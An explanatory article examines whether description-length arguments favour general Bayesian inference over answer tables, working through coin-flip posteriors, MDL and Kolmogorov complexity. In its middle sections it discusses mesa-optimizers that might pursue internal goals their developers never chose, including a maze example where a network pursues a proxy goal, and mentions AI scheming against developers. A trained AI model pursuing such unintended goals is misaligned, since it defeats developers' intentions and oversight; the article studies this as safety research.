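# The description-length argument that general inference is the shortest map from datasets to posteriors

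## Datasets, posteriors and description length

The description-length argument for general inference concerns neural networks that take a dataset as input and return probabilities for the possible explanations of that data. Such a network could store an answer for every dataset it might receive, or it could use one general procedure that computes the answer from any dataset. According to the argument, the procedure takes less space to write down, because a table of answers gets longer with every dataset it covers and the procedure does not. Training that favors short solutions should therefore tend to find the procedure. The argument draws on Bayesian statistics, which defines the right answer for each dataset, and on algorithmic information theory, which measures the length of the shortest program for a task.

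Whether the shortest solution is a general procedure matters for AI safety, because if it is, training that favours short solutions may produce networks that compute answers at run time instead of recalling them. Some safety researchers fear that this computation could include search, in which a network compares possible answers or actions against an internal goal that its developers never chose. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made a compression argument for this possibility in 2019, in their work on learned optimizers. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, raises the same possibility, though its author thought that powerful search would be hard inside a network that takes a fixed number of steps per output. The question also bears on proposals such as Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, which would deliberately train a network to output Bayesian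 posteriors.

### Bayes' rule on three coin flips

A hypothesis is a candidate explanation of some data, and the hypothesis space is the set of candidates among which the data must decide. Each hypothesis has a prior, which is its probability before anyone looks at the data, and a likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the data that actually turned up. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the result:

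P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here H is a hypothesis and D is the data. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The denominator P(D) is the sum of prior times likelihood over the whole hypothesis space, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

Chedid (2026) works through a small example in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*. Someone picks one of two biased coins at random and flips it three times. Coin 1 lands on side A with probability 0.8 and side B with probability 0.2, and coin 2 has these probabilities reversed. The flips come out AAB. The likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under coin 1 and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 under coin 2. Multiplying each by the prior of one half gives 0.064 and 0.016, which sum to 0.080. Dividing by that sum gives a posterior of 0.8 for coin 1 and 0.2 for coin 2.

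The posterior also gives a forecast for the fourth flip. Coin 1 lands on A with probability 0.8 and coin 2 with probability 0.2. Weighting these by the coins' posterior probabilities, also 0.8 and 0.2, gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is called the posterior predictive probability of A. It differs from both coins' own probabilities because it also accounts for the remaining uncertainty about which coin is being flipped.

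Three flips can come out in eight ways, and the same arithmetic covers them all.

| Flips | Posterior of coin 1 | Posterior of coin 2 | Chance that the next flip is A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.791 |
| AAB, ABA, BAA | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.680 |
| ABB, BAB, BBA | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.320 |
| BBB | 0.015 | 0.985 | 0.209 |

The whole table is a single function, called the posterior map, that takes a dataset and returns a posterior or the predictions that follow from it. The argument is about the description length of this function. In ordinary statistics the analyst has one dataset and wants one posterior, but here the focus is on the rule that connects every possible dataset to its posterior.

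The function can also be written as a formula. Chedid shows that the posterior in this example depends only on s, the number of As minus the number of Bs. The posterior of coin 1 is 4^s / (1 + 4^s). For AAB, s is 1 and the formula gives 4/5. The formula reproduces every row of the table and also covers longer sequences, which the table does not. It is this short partly because the coins mirror each other and have equal priors. With biases of 0.8 and 0.3, a formula would still work, but it would need both counts and a few more constants.

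### Training a network to compute the posterior map

With two coins, P(D) is a sum of two terms, but with a realistic model it may be a sum over billions of hypotheses or an integral over a continuous space, and usually nobody can compute it exactly. The standard remedy is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that move randomly through the hypothesis space and visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. These algorithms take time to run and must start again for each new dataset.

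Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, describe amortized inference as a large one-off computation that trains a network on many simulated or historical inference problems, after which the network produces an approximate posterior for a new dataset with very little extra computation. The term comes from accounting, because the computation used in training is spread over all the later uses. Shreshtth and colleagues add that accuracy falls when the process that generated the new data differs from the one that generated the training data.

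A network can learn to output posteriors even when nobody can compute the posteriors to train it on. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced a method for this, called a prior-data fitted network, in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. A computer draws a hypothesis from the prior, generates a dataset from that hypothesis and hides one of the labels. The network receives the rest of the dataset and assigns probabilities to the possible values of the hidden label. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true value. Training adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats the process with a new hypothesis.

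In the coin example, suppose the network sees three flips in each round and has to forecast the fourth. Among the rounds in which it sees AAB, coin 1 produced the flips 80% of the time, so the fourth flip is A in 68% of them. If the network gives A a probability of q, its average penalty over those rounds is −0.68 log q − 0.32 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.68. The Bayesian answer therefore minimizes the training penalty, even though the training code doesn't include Bayes' rule.

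Müller and colleagues prove more generally that the expected penalty equals, up to a constant that the network cannot influence, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions) from the true posterior predictive to the network's output. If some setting of the weights reproduces the posterior predictive exactly, then training that reaches the lowest possible penalty reproduces it too. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, also prove that the posterior predictive is the best function for the network to compute, but they note that the theorem does not establish whether a given type of network can represent that function or find it by training.

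In practice the approximation can be very good. Müller and colleagues tested their networks on Gaussian processes, which are priors over smooth functions for which the exact answer is known. The network's means and confidence intervals almost matched the exact ones. When they also made the settings of the Gaussian process uncertain, which removes the exact solution, the network came closer to the true predictive than two standard approximations. It ran more than 200 times faster than the first and at least 1,000 times faster than the second, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) summarizes experiments by Reuter and colleagues, who trained transformers to output posteriors over hidden variables and compared them with samples from high-quality Monte Carlo runs. The network often stayed close to the Bayesian baseline even when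 the test datasets came from a different distribution, a milder picture than Shreshtth and colleagues give.

### Sequence models as amortized learners

A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, reads a sequence and gives probabilities for the next element. Suppose its training data consists of many sequences, each generated by a different hypothesis, such as a coin picked afresh for every sequence. At each position, the elements so far are the dataset and the next element is the hidden label. A sequence of a hundred flips therefore contains a hundred inference problems, one for each dataset size from zero to ninety-nine flips. Training on next-element prediction is amortized inference, and the function with the lowest loss maps each dataset to the posterior predictive distribution.

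In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model to learn a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty et al., 2025) describes the weights as a learning algorithm and the activations produced by an input as holding the model that the algorithm has fitted to that input. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan et al., 2025) groups in-context learning and prior-data fitted networks with learned optimizers, which are networks that output weight updates for another model.

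Agarwal and colleagues tested how closely small transformers approach the exact map. In one task, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time. For a new input, the correct posterior predictive gives equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared. There are 20 factorial possible pairings, about 2.4 × 10^18, so training could cover only a tiny fraction of them. On 2,000 held-out pairings, a transformer with 2.67 million weights matched the entropy of the correct distribution (its uncertainty in bits) to within 0.003 bits on average. A feedforward network of the same size, with no attention mechanism for moving information between positions, was off by 1.85 bits.

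That result rules out a network that looks up each pairing in memory. It leaves the form of the computation less settled, since many programs can produce the same outputs, and Agarwal and colleagues present their claim as one about the input-output function. The task also has the advantage of a known right answer, whereas ordinary text has no exact posterior to check a language model against.

### Measuring length in bits

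We can compare different programs for the same function by their description length, the number of bits it takes to write an object down in a fixed code. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares sequences of 10,000 binary digits. One is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program with a loop can print. Another comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability the shortest program that prints it does little more than quote it in full.

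The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that prints the object and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Most strings have high complexity. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so a compression scheme can shorten fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings by more than ten bits.

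Kolmogorov complexity is defined for functions as well as strings. In Chedid's definition, a program for a probability distribution takes an input and a precision and returns the probability to that precision, so it never has to print infinitely many decimals. The complexity of a posterior map is therefore the length of the shortest program that takes any dataset and a precision and returns the posterior to that precision.

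The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant. Programs written in language X can run on a machine that runs language Y if they are preceded by an interpreter for X written in Y. The interpreter has a fixed length, so the shortest program in Y is never longer than the shortest program in X plus that constant. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, accordingly treat complexity as a property of the object itself, up to an additive constant. However, *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice, and Grünwald warns that for small samples the choice of language may decide which explanation counts as simplest. Changing the language can reverse a difference of a few bits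 between two programs, but a difference that keeps growing with the size of the problem will eventually exceed any constant.

Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so no program can take an arbitrary object and return the shortest program that prints it. The length of any program that prints the object is an upper bound on its complexity, but no general method can show that no shorter program exists. Practical work therefore uses restricted codes, for which a computer can find the shortest description.

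The best-known of these is the two-part code, which first describes a hypothesis and then uses it to describe the data. Its total length is L(H) + L(D | H), and the minimum description length principle picks the hypothesis with the smallest total. A good code for the data uses about log2(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p. For the flips AAB, naming one of the two coins takes 1 bit. Encoding the flips then takes log2(1/0.128) = 2.97 bits with coin 1 and 4.97 with coin 2, for totals of 3.97 and 5.97. Coin 1's total is exactly 2 bits shorter, which is the base-2 logarithm of the fourfold ratio between the posteriors.

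Both totals exceed the 3 bits needed to write out AAB directly, because with only three flips, stating a hypothesis takes more bits than it saves. With longer data, a hypothesis can save bits overall. Grünwald's third sequence of 10,000 digits has about four times as many 0s as 1s. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) analyses a code that first states how many 1s there are and then which of the sequences with that many 1s it is. If exactly 2,000 of the digits are 1s, the first part takes about 13 bits and the second about 7,213, so the total is more than a quarter shorter than the original 10,000.

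A curve with more adjustable coefficients fits a set of points better, which shortens L(D | H), the description of the data given the hypothesis, but each coefficient lengthens L(H), the description of the hypothesis. Grünwald calls L(H) the problematic part, since the same hypothesis can have a short description in one code and a long one in another.

A trained network can be the hypothesis in a two-part code. Elmoznino and colleagues show that the next-element loss is then the length of the data part. Someone who has the network can encode a sequence one element at a time, using log2(1/p) bits for an element the network gives probability p, and the sum is the loss over the whole sequence. On AAB, the ideal predictor for the two coins uses 1 bit, then 0.56, then 2.09, or 3.64 in all. The receiver needs the same network to decode the message, so the total description length also includes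 the length of the network's program. Ordinary training minimizes the loss but does not directly penalize the length of that program. Any bias towards short programs has to come from elsewhere, such as the design of the network, the training algorithm or the variety of the data. Elmoznino and colleagues cite research indicating that gradient descent on deep networks favors simple solutions.

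## The argument: a table of answers against an updating rule

### The 2019 argument about policies

The 2019 version of the argument is about actions, not posteriors. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a network that is itself an optimizer. They count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents internally. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm for neural networks, meets this definition because it searches through settings of the weights for ones with a low loss. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer and a trained network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

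*Risks from Learned Optimization* makes a compression argument about tasks in which good performance requires a complex policy, meaning a complex rule for turning what a system observes into what it does. The paper says that base optimizers generally favor learned algorithms of lower complexity, so training should tend to look for a compressed version of the policy. One way to compress it is to exploit general features of the task, as a search procedure does, instead of memorizing the right output for each input. The weights then only have to encode how to search, and the details of the behavior appear when the search runs. The network can also work out the important features of its surroundings at run time, so training doesn't have to build them in.

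Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a learned algorithm that receives a maze and must output a path from start to finish. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of the turns has a high description length, while an algorithm that solves any maze is fairly short. If the route passes 5,000 forks, each with two ways out, listing the turns takes 5,000 bits, and a route twice as long takes 10,000. A program that explores outward from the start until it reaches the exit has the same length for both. A base optimizer that selects for short programs might therefore find a solver for all mazes, even if training contained only one. This depends on the maze being part of the input, since a solver that had to store the maze as well could easily be longer than the list of turns.

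The effect should be strongest where the details vary a great deal but the high-level features stay the same. Chess, shogi and Go have enormous numbers of board positions, and a tree search guided by rules of thumb works well in all of them. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. A classifier trained on random noise has no general pattern to exploit, and Hubinger and colleagues expect it to gain little or nothing from compression.

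The argument depends heavily on the premise that training favors low complexity. Hubinger and colleagues list several possible sources of this bias, including penalties on the weights, restrictions on the architecture, the tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions even without penalties, and the fixed size of the network. They add that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it may miss a good algorithm if all the similar ones perform badly. Joe Carlsmith, writing about AI systems that might scheme against their developers, says discussions of this bias are often vague about what "simplicity" means and in what sense training selects for it. He reads Hubinger's notion as the length of the code needed to write the algorithm. The post *inner search processes are not compute efficient* objects that this measure ignores how much computation an algorithm uses, whereas ordinary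 training works within a fixed amount. The post grants that search may do better in randomized mazes, which offer no shortcuts.

### A fixed budget divided among N cases

The maze example concerns length, but Hubinger and colleagues also give a small mathematical model of training effort. They measure optimization power in bits, counting how many times a process halves the set of candidates. Picking one policy out of 1,024, for example, takes 10 bits.

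Suppose an environment contains N different instances, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimizer has P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It can spend some of them on producing a network that does x bits of optimization by itself at run time, which costs f(x) bits. The rest goes into tuning the network's behavior directly, and the base optimizer has to spread this tuning over all N instances. The network's own optimization needs no spreading, because the network applies all of it to whichever instance it faces. The total optimization applied to each instance is

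(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this as large as possible, with f(x) no larger than P.

For example, suppose P is 10,000 bits and a network that does 20 bits of search at run time takes 500 bits to find.

| Number of instances | Bits per instance with tuning only | Bits per instance with tuning and search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 950 + 20 = 970 |
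| 100 | 100 | 95 + 20 = 115 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.5 + 20 = 29.5 |

Search becomes worthwhile when N exceeds f(x)/x, which is 25 here. As N grows further, tuning contributes almost nothing to any one instance, and nearly all the optimization has to happen at run time. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. Plants follow fairly simple policies that evolution tuned directly, while animals with nervous systems can do their own optimization in circumstances their ancestors never faced.

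The result depends on several assumptions, some of which the paper calls questionable. It assumes that the instances have nothing in common, so tuning for one does not help with another. The paper's definition of N is also vague, since an environment can be divided into instances at several levels of detail. The result also assumes that f(x) does not depend on N, on the grounds that a search algorithm looks much the same wherever it runs, though Hubinger and colleagues concede that f(x) cannot be completely independent of the environment. Finally, x has an upper limit because a network has limited computation for each output.

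The model is about selection during training, but it resembles a comparison of program lengths. Tuning requires selection for every instance, much as a table needs an entry for each one, while search requires it only once, like writing a procedure. Selection and program length are also linked, since P bits of selection can fix at most about P bits of stored answers.

### What changes when the output is a posterior

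In inference, the dataset corresponds to the maze and the posterior to the path. The answer table corresponds to the list of turns, and the updating rule to the maze solver. The dataset, like the maze, is part of the input, so it does not add to the description length of either the table or the rule.

Unlike a maze solver, which must choose one path, a program for the posterior map reports a probability for every hypothesis, so it need not be an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. Chedid's formula for two mirrored coins, 4^s / (1 + 4^s), contains no search or objective. Other ways of computing posteriors do use search, such as methods that adjust an approximate posterior step by step until it fits. The argument for general inference therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the argument about policies. It favors a general procedure but gives no direct reason to expect a network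 with goals of its own.

Posteriors also consist of real numbers, whereas a path is a finite list of turns. A table has to round the real numbers, so its length depends on how many bits it keeps for each one.

Most importantly, not every dataset needs its own answer, because many datasets share a posterior. In the example of two coins and three flips, AAB, ABA and BAA all gave 0.8 for coin 1. The relevant count for a well-designed table is therefore the number of distinct posteriors, which can be far smaller than the number of datasets.

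Description length can also enter Bayesian inference through the prior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the Scientist AI proposal, uses a prior that favors theories with short descriptions. If a theory contains 10 extra bits of hidden instructions, its prior falls by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. That penalty applies to each hypothesis, whereas the argument about tables and rules concerns the length of the program that computes the posterior over all the hypotheses. A short program can still give most of the probability to a long hypothesis if the data support it strongly enough.

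### Three encodings and their lengths

Let N now be the number of possible datasets and M the number of hypotheses, and let each stored number take b bits. A posterior over M hypotheses takes M − 1 numbers, because the probabilities sum to one, which determines the last. There are three natural ways to write down the posterior map.

| Encoding | Contents | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer table | One posterior for each possible dataset | N × (M − 1) × b, plus a short lookup program |
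| Hypothesis list | Every hypothesis and its prior, plus an updating rule | M × h + (M − 1) × b + U |
| Generator | A rule that produces the hypotheses and their priors, plus an updating rule | G + U |

Here h is the number of bits needed to describe one hypothesis, U is the length of the updating rule and G is the length of the generator. The answer table can list the posteriors in a fixed order, so it doesn't have to store the datasets.

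The length of the answer table is proportional to N, which grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. With n yes-or-no observations there are 2^n possible datasets, so each further observation doubles the table. The hypothesis list does not grow with N, but it grows with M because it stores every hypothesis separately. The generator does not grow with N either, and it grows with M only by the few bits needed to write down M.

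Researchers have found something like a hypothesis list inside a transformer. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes how a network that has memorized its training tasks can do Bayesian inference among them. The network's activations encode the posterior probability of each task. The network looks up each stored task's prediction for the next element and averages these predictions, weighted by the probabilities, which the paper calls a "finite lookup-and-mix computation". The paper proves that activations with the right geometry, plus two further transformer blocks, are enough to approximate the Bayesian prediction. This shows that a transformer can represent the computation, but does not show whether training produces it.

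For some tasks, a list would be too long for a transformer to store. In the pairing task of Agarwal and colleagues, naming a single pairing takes about 61 bits, so a list of all of them would take about 1.5 × 10^20 bits. The weights of their transformer, at 32 bits each, total only about 85 million bits. A generator for this task can be written in one line that makes all one-to-one pairings equally likely. The updating rule for predictions is almost as short.

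### Eleven biases and twenty flips

The gain depends heavily on which table the procedure is compared with. Suppose a coin's bias towards heads is one of 11 values, 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, each with a prior of 1/11. Someone flips the coin 20 times, and the program must return the posterior over the 11 biases, using 16 bits for each number. The probabilities sum to 1, so ten of them determine the eleventh, and one posterior takes 10 × 16 = 160 bits.

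A table with an entry for every sequence of flips has 2^20 entries, or 1,048,576. At 160 bits each, they take 167,772,160 bits, about 21 megabytes. Suppose a program for the same map takes 2,000 bits, including both the generator and the updating rule. It has to raise each bias to the power of the number of heads, multiply by the corresponding term for tails, and divide by the total. In Python this fits in about a hundred characters, or some 800 bits, but Python already supplies powers, division and lists, which a program in a more minimal language would have to define. The table over sequences is about 84,000 times as long as the 2,000-bit program.

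But the table doesn't need a row for every sequence. The likelihood of a sequence is a product with one factor per flip, and the order of the factors doesn't matter, so the posterior depends only on the number of heads. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. With 20 flips there are 21 possible counts, so a table with one posterior per count takes 21 × 160 = 3,360 bits, plus a few instructions for counting heads and finding the right row. The program is still shorter, but by a factor of less than two.

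A second symmetry shortens the table further. The 11 biases are evenly spaced around one half and have equal priors, so swapping heads and tails reverses the order of the posterior. For example, the posterior for 14 heads is the posterior for 6 heads read backwards. The table can therefore leave out the rows for 11 to 20 heads, which reduces it to 11 × 160 = 1,760 bits plus an instruction to reverse the row when needed. This is about the same length as the stipulated program, and which is shorter depends on the programming language.

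The comparison also changes with the number of flips.

| Flips | Table over sequences | Table keyed to the number of heads | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,280 bits | 640 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 20 | 167,772,160 bits | 3,360 bits | 2,000 bits |
| 100 | about 2 × 10^32 bits | 16,160 bits | 2,000 bits |

Both tables are shorter than the program for three flips and longer for a hundred, though at a hundred the table keyed to the number of heads is only eight times longer.

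The result is similar for a sequence model, which predicts each flip from the ones before it. Its output is one number instead of ten, but it needs an answer for every dataset size from 0 to 19 flips. A table over sequences needs about a million numbers, or 16.8 million bits, while a table keyed to the length and the number of heads needs 210 numbers, which happens to be 3,360 bits again.

A table for coin flips can be unusually small because each flip has only two outcomes. If each observation instead takes one of 1,000 values, 20 observations can produce about 5 × 10^41 different sets of counts, even ignoring their order. A table can stay small in this case only if the hypotheses have some structure that reduces the counts to a shorter summary. Finding that summary is already part of what the updating rule does. A table keyed to the number of heads stores the answers, but its lookup program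 relies on the order of the flips being irrelevant to the likelihood.

With only 11 hypotheses, replacing the generator with a list adds at most 336 bits to the program, 11 × 16 = 176 for the biases and 160 for the priors. The choice between a list and a generator matters only when there are many more hypotheses.

### The shortest program for the posterior map

The lengths so far are for particular encodings, and a shorter encoding might exist. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem because it is the length of the shortest program that produces the object. If the observations are independent and identically distributed given the hypothesis, and there are finitely many hypotheses, each with a non-zero prior, then the shortest program for the posterior map has the same length, up to a constant, as the shortest program for the prior and the likelihood ratios.

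A likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. Pick one hypothesis as a reference, call it R, and put it first in the list so that a program can find it. R must give every possible observation a non-zero probability. For a hypothesis H and an observation y, the likelihood ratio is

r(H, y) = P(y | H) / P(y | R)

In the example with 11 coins, the fair coin can be the reference R. The coin with bias 0.8 then has a ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for heads and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for tails. A coin with bias 0 could not be the reference, because it gives heads probability 0 and the ratio for heads would require dividing by zero.

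The proof has two halves, one for each direction. In the first, a program that computes the prior and the ratios becomes a program for the posterior map. Dividing every likelihood in Bayes' rule by the likelihood under R doesn't change the result, because the same factor appears above and below the line. For a dataset D with observations y1 to yn, this gives

P(H | D) = P(H) × r(H, y1) × … × r(H, yn) / Z

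where Z is the sum of the same expression over all hypotheses. The instructions for multiplying, adding and dividing are the same whatever the hypotheses are. The posterior map is therefore at most a constant number of bits longer than the prior and the ratios.

In the second half, a program for the posterior map becomes a program for the prior and the ratios. Run it on the empty dataset, and it returns the prior, since there is no evidence to take into account. Then run it on a dataset that contains the single observation y. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the ratio, so

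r(H, y) = [P(H | y) / P(R | y)] × [P(R) / P(H)]

Neither division is by zero, because R has a non-zero posterior after any observation and every hypothesis has a non-zero prior. Repeating this for any H and y recovers every ratio. These instructions also have a fixed length, so the shortest description of the prior and the ratios is at most a constant number of bits longer than that of the posterior map. Grünwald and Vitányi use similar reasoning to show that a probability distribution concentrated on a single string is at least as complex as the string, up to a constant, because a program can reconstruct the string from the distribution.

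Putting the two halves together gives

K(posterior map) = K(prior and likelihood ratios), up to a constant

The constant depends on the programming language. It does not depend on the hypotheses or on the number of observations.

In the coin example, the posteriors after no flips, one head and one tail determine the whole map, for any number of flips. After one head, the posterior of the coin with bias 0.8 is 0.8/5.5, or 0.145, and that of the fair coin is 0.5/5.5, or 0.091. The priors are equal, so the ratio between these posteriors is the likelihood ratio, 1.6. After one tail, the ratio is 0.4. After 16 heads and 4 tails, the coin with bias 0.8 is therefore 1.6^16 × 0.4^4, or about 47, times as probable as the fair coin.

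Independence makes this possible. Without it, the same calculation recovers the likelihood ratio of each whole dataset, but we may not be able to build these ratios up from single observations. The equality also requires a map that accepts datasets of every size, including the empty one.

The ratios appear instead of the likelihoods because the posterior does not depend on features of the data that have the same probability under every hypothesis. If each flip came with a photograph of the sky, and the sky had nothing to do with the coin's bias, the probabilities of the photographs would cancel out, so the program would not need to model the sky.

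A network trained to predict the next element needs the full likelihood to forecast both the next photograph and the next flip, but it may be able to ignore parts of the prior. Suppose two hypotheses make identical predictions, and the prior divides their combined probability between them in a proportion that takes a thousand digits to write down. A program for the posterior has to reproduce that proportion, but a program for the predictions can treat the two hypotheses as one. The predictions can always be computed from the prior and the likelihood, but they do not always determine the prior.

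### Many procedures for one function

The equality is about a function, and many programs can compute the same function. For the coins, one program could update the posterior and rescale it after every flip. Another could count the heads first and then compute the powers. A third could add logarithms and convert them to probabilities at the end. Their lengths might differ by a few dozen bits, and a change of programming language could reverse their ranking by length. The length of the shortest program therefore doesn't determine which of these procedures a network runs.

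Hubinger and colleagues similarly argue that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, which its behavior alone cannot establish. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle without running any optimization algorithm. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said that a network with an internal objective and a network with a collection of rules of thumb can produce identical results in training. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had "no idea", though he guessed that most systems at the time were not.

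He was mainly concerned with networks that give the same answers on the training data but different answers elsewhere. In his example, a network learns to solve small mazes that have a green arrow at the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the network may head for the exit or for the arrow, and its behavior in training doesn't show which. Two programs that compute the same posterior map never diverge in this way, because they return the same answer on every dataset. They can still differ in speed and in what researchers find when they examine the network's internals. Answers may diverge when a network matches the posterior map only on the datasets it has seen, because many different functions do that.

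### The cost of the model

The equality also gives a lower bound on the length of any program that computes the posterior map. The updating rule adds a constant, but every such program has to contain the prior and the likelihood ratios in some form. This includes neural networks, since the weights and the code that runs them together form a program.

Suppose there are 1,000 coins besides the fair one, each with an arbitrary 16-bit number as its bias, so that writing down the biases takes 16,000 bits. Few strings can be compressed by much, so for almost all such collections the shortest program for the posterior map takes at least about 16,000 bits, less the constant. A better updating rule cannot reduce this, because the biases can be recovered from any program that computes the posteriors. If the biases were instead 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, one line of code could generate them all.

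For a large enough dataset, an updating rule will beat a table over sequences in both cases, because the table doubles in size with every flip while the program stays the same length. But the program for the arbitrary biases is a list of hypotheses, or something equally long. It updates correctly among its 1,001 coins and gives no probability to any other coin. A network that has found this program does Bayesian inference, but it could still fail on a task outside the set it was trained on. To handle new hypotheses, it needs a rule that covers them, and a preference for short programs will lead to one only if the hypothesis space is regular enough for the rule to be shorter than the list.

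## How large and how structured the hypothesis space must be

A list of hypotheses, unlike an answer table, does not grow with the number of datasets, so a program that generates the hypotheses saves length only if it is shorter than the list. Whether it is shorter depends much more on how the hypotheses relate to each other than on how many there are.

### The break-even number of hypotheses

A list and a generator can use the same updating rule, so its length cancels when we compare them. Let s be the number of bits the list stores for each hypothesis, including its prior, and let E be the generator's extra length, meaning the code that it needs and a list does not. A list of M hypotheses takes about M × s bits, so the generator is shorter when

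M × s > E, or M > E / s

The break-even number of hypotheses is therefore E/s. For the evenly spaced coins, a bias and a prior take 16 bits each, so s is 32. If the code that steps through the biases and gives them equal priors takes 300 bits, the break-even point is between 9 and 10 coins, just below the 11 coins in the earlier example.

A few dozen hypotheses are usually enough if E stays roughly constant as M grows. If E grows in proportion to M, adding hypotheses lengthens the generator as fast as it lengthens the list, and the generator may never become the shorter of the two.

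### Conjunctions over ten attributes

A conjunction is a concept that applies only when all of its requirements hold. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten yes/no attributes, in which attributes 2 and 7 must be true, attribute 6 must be false and the rest do not matter. Each attribute can be required true, required false or ignored, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 conjunctions.

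If all the conjunctions have equal priors and every example is labeled correctly, each conjunction gives each label a likelihood of 1 or 0. Each example eliminates the conjunctions that would have labeled it wrongly, and the rest remain equally probable.

Suppose the first example is labeled "yes". For each attribute, a surviving conjunction must either ignore it or require the example's value, which leaves 2^10 = 1,024 conjunctions. A second "yes" example differs from the first on four attributes, which the survivors must ignore, so 2^6 = 64 remain. A third example is labeled "no". Of the six attributes on which the first two agree, it matches them on four and differs on the other two, P and Q. The 16 conjunctions that ignore both P and Q would label it "yes", so they drop out and 48 remain.

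For a new input that matches the shared values except on P, only the 16 surviving conjunctions that ignore P and require Q output "yes". There are 48 survivors, so the posterior predictive probability of "yes" is one third. Before the "no" example, it was 32/64, or one half.

One conjunction takes 10 × log2(3) = 15.85 bits to write down, so a list of all 59,049 takes about 936,000 bits. A generator can instead count from 0 to 59,048 and write each number in base three, with 0 for an ignored attribute, 1 for required true and 2 for required false. The example conjunction from Bhattamishra and colleagues is 0100021000, which is number 6,750. In Python, an expression of about 30 characters, or 240 bits, can generate the whole space. If we allow 300 bits for the generator and the equal priors, they take fewer bits than a list once there are more than about 19 conjunctions (300/15.85).

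An answer table is far longer than the list. A labeled example takes 11 bits, ten for the attributes and one for the label, so five examples allow 2^55 input sequences, about 3.6 × 10^16. A well-designed table could be shorter, because some of these sequences contradict themselves and reordering the examples does not change the posterior, but it would still be very long. There are about 9.3 × 10^12 datasets in which five different inputs all have the label "no", and each has its own posterior. This is because a conjunction that specifies a value for all ten attributes labels exactly one input "yes", so five "no" labels eliminate exactly five of these conjunctions, and any other set of five inputs eliminates a different five. Even at one bit per posterior, a table covering only these datasets would be about ten million times as long as the list.

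The same counts for other numbers of attributes show where the generator starts to win and how fast the gap grows.

| Attributes | Conjunctions | List, in bits | Generator, in bits | Sequences of five labeled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 128 | about 300 | 2^20 |
| 4 | 81 | 514 | about 300 | 2^25 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 936,000 | about 300 | 2^55 |
| 28 | 2.3 × 10^13 | 1.0 × 10^15 | about 300 | 2^145 |
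| 100 | 5.2 × 10^47 | 8.2 × 10^49 | about 300 | 2^505 |

Going from 10 to 100 attributes changes one number in the generator, which takes 7 binary digits instead of 4.

With ten attributes, a network can store the whole list. The transformer that Agarwal and colleagues trained on the pairing task has about 85 million bits of weights, about 90 times what the list needs, so only a bias toward shorter programs would lead such a network to the generator. With 28 attributes, the list is about 12 million times too long for those weights. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on conjunctions over 28 attributes, and after 69 labeled examples the networks predicted the label of the 70th with 100% accuracy. The training conjunctions required about 30% of the attributes on average. The networks still did well on conjunctions with twice as many requirements, but their accuracy fell when more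 than 80% of the attributes were required. They had learned something much more general than a list, but not a procedure that works equally well over the whole space.

### Hypotheses with nothing in common

If the 59,049 hypotheses were arbitrary concepts instead of conjunctions, the list would grow to about 60.5 million bits. Ten attributes allow 1,024 different inputs, and each input can independently be in or out of an arbitrary concept, so writing down one concept takes 1,024 bits.

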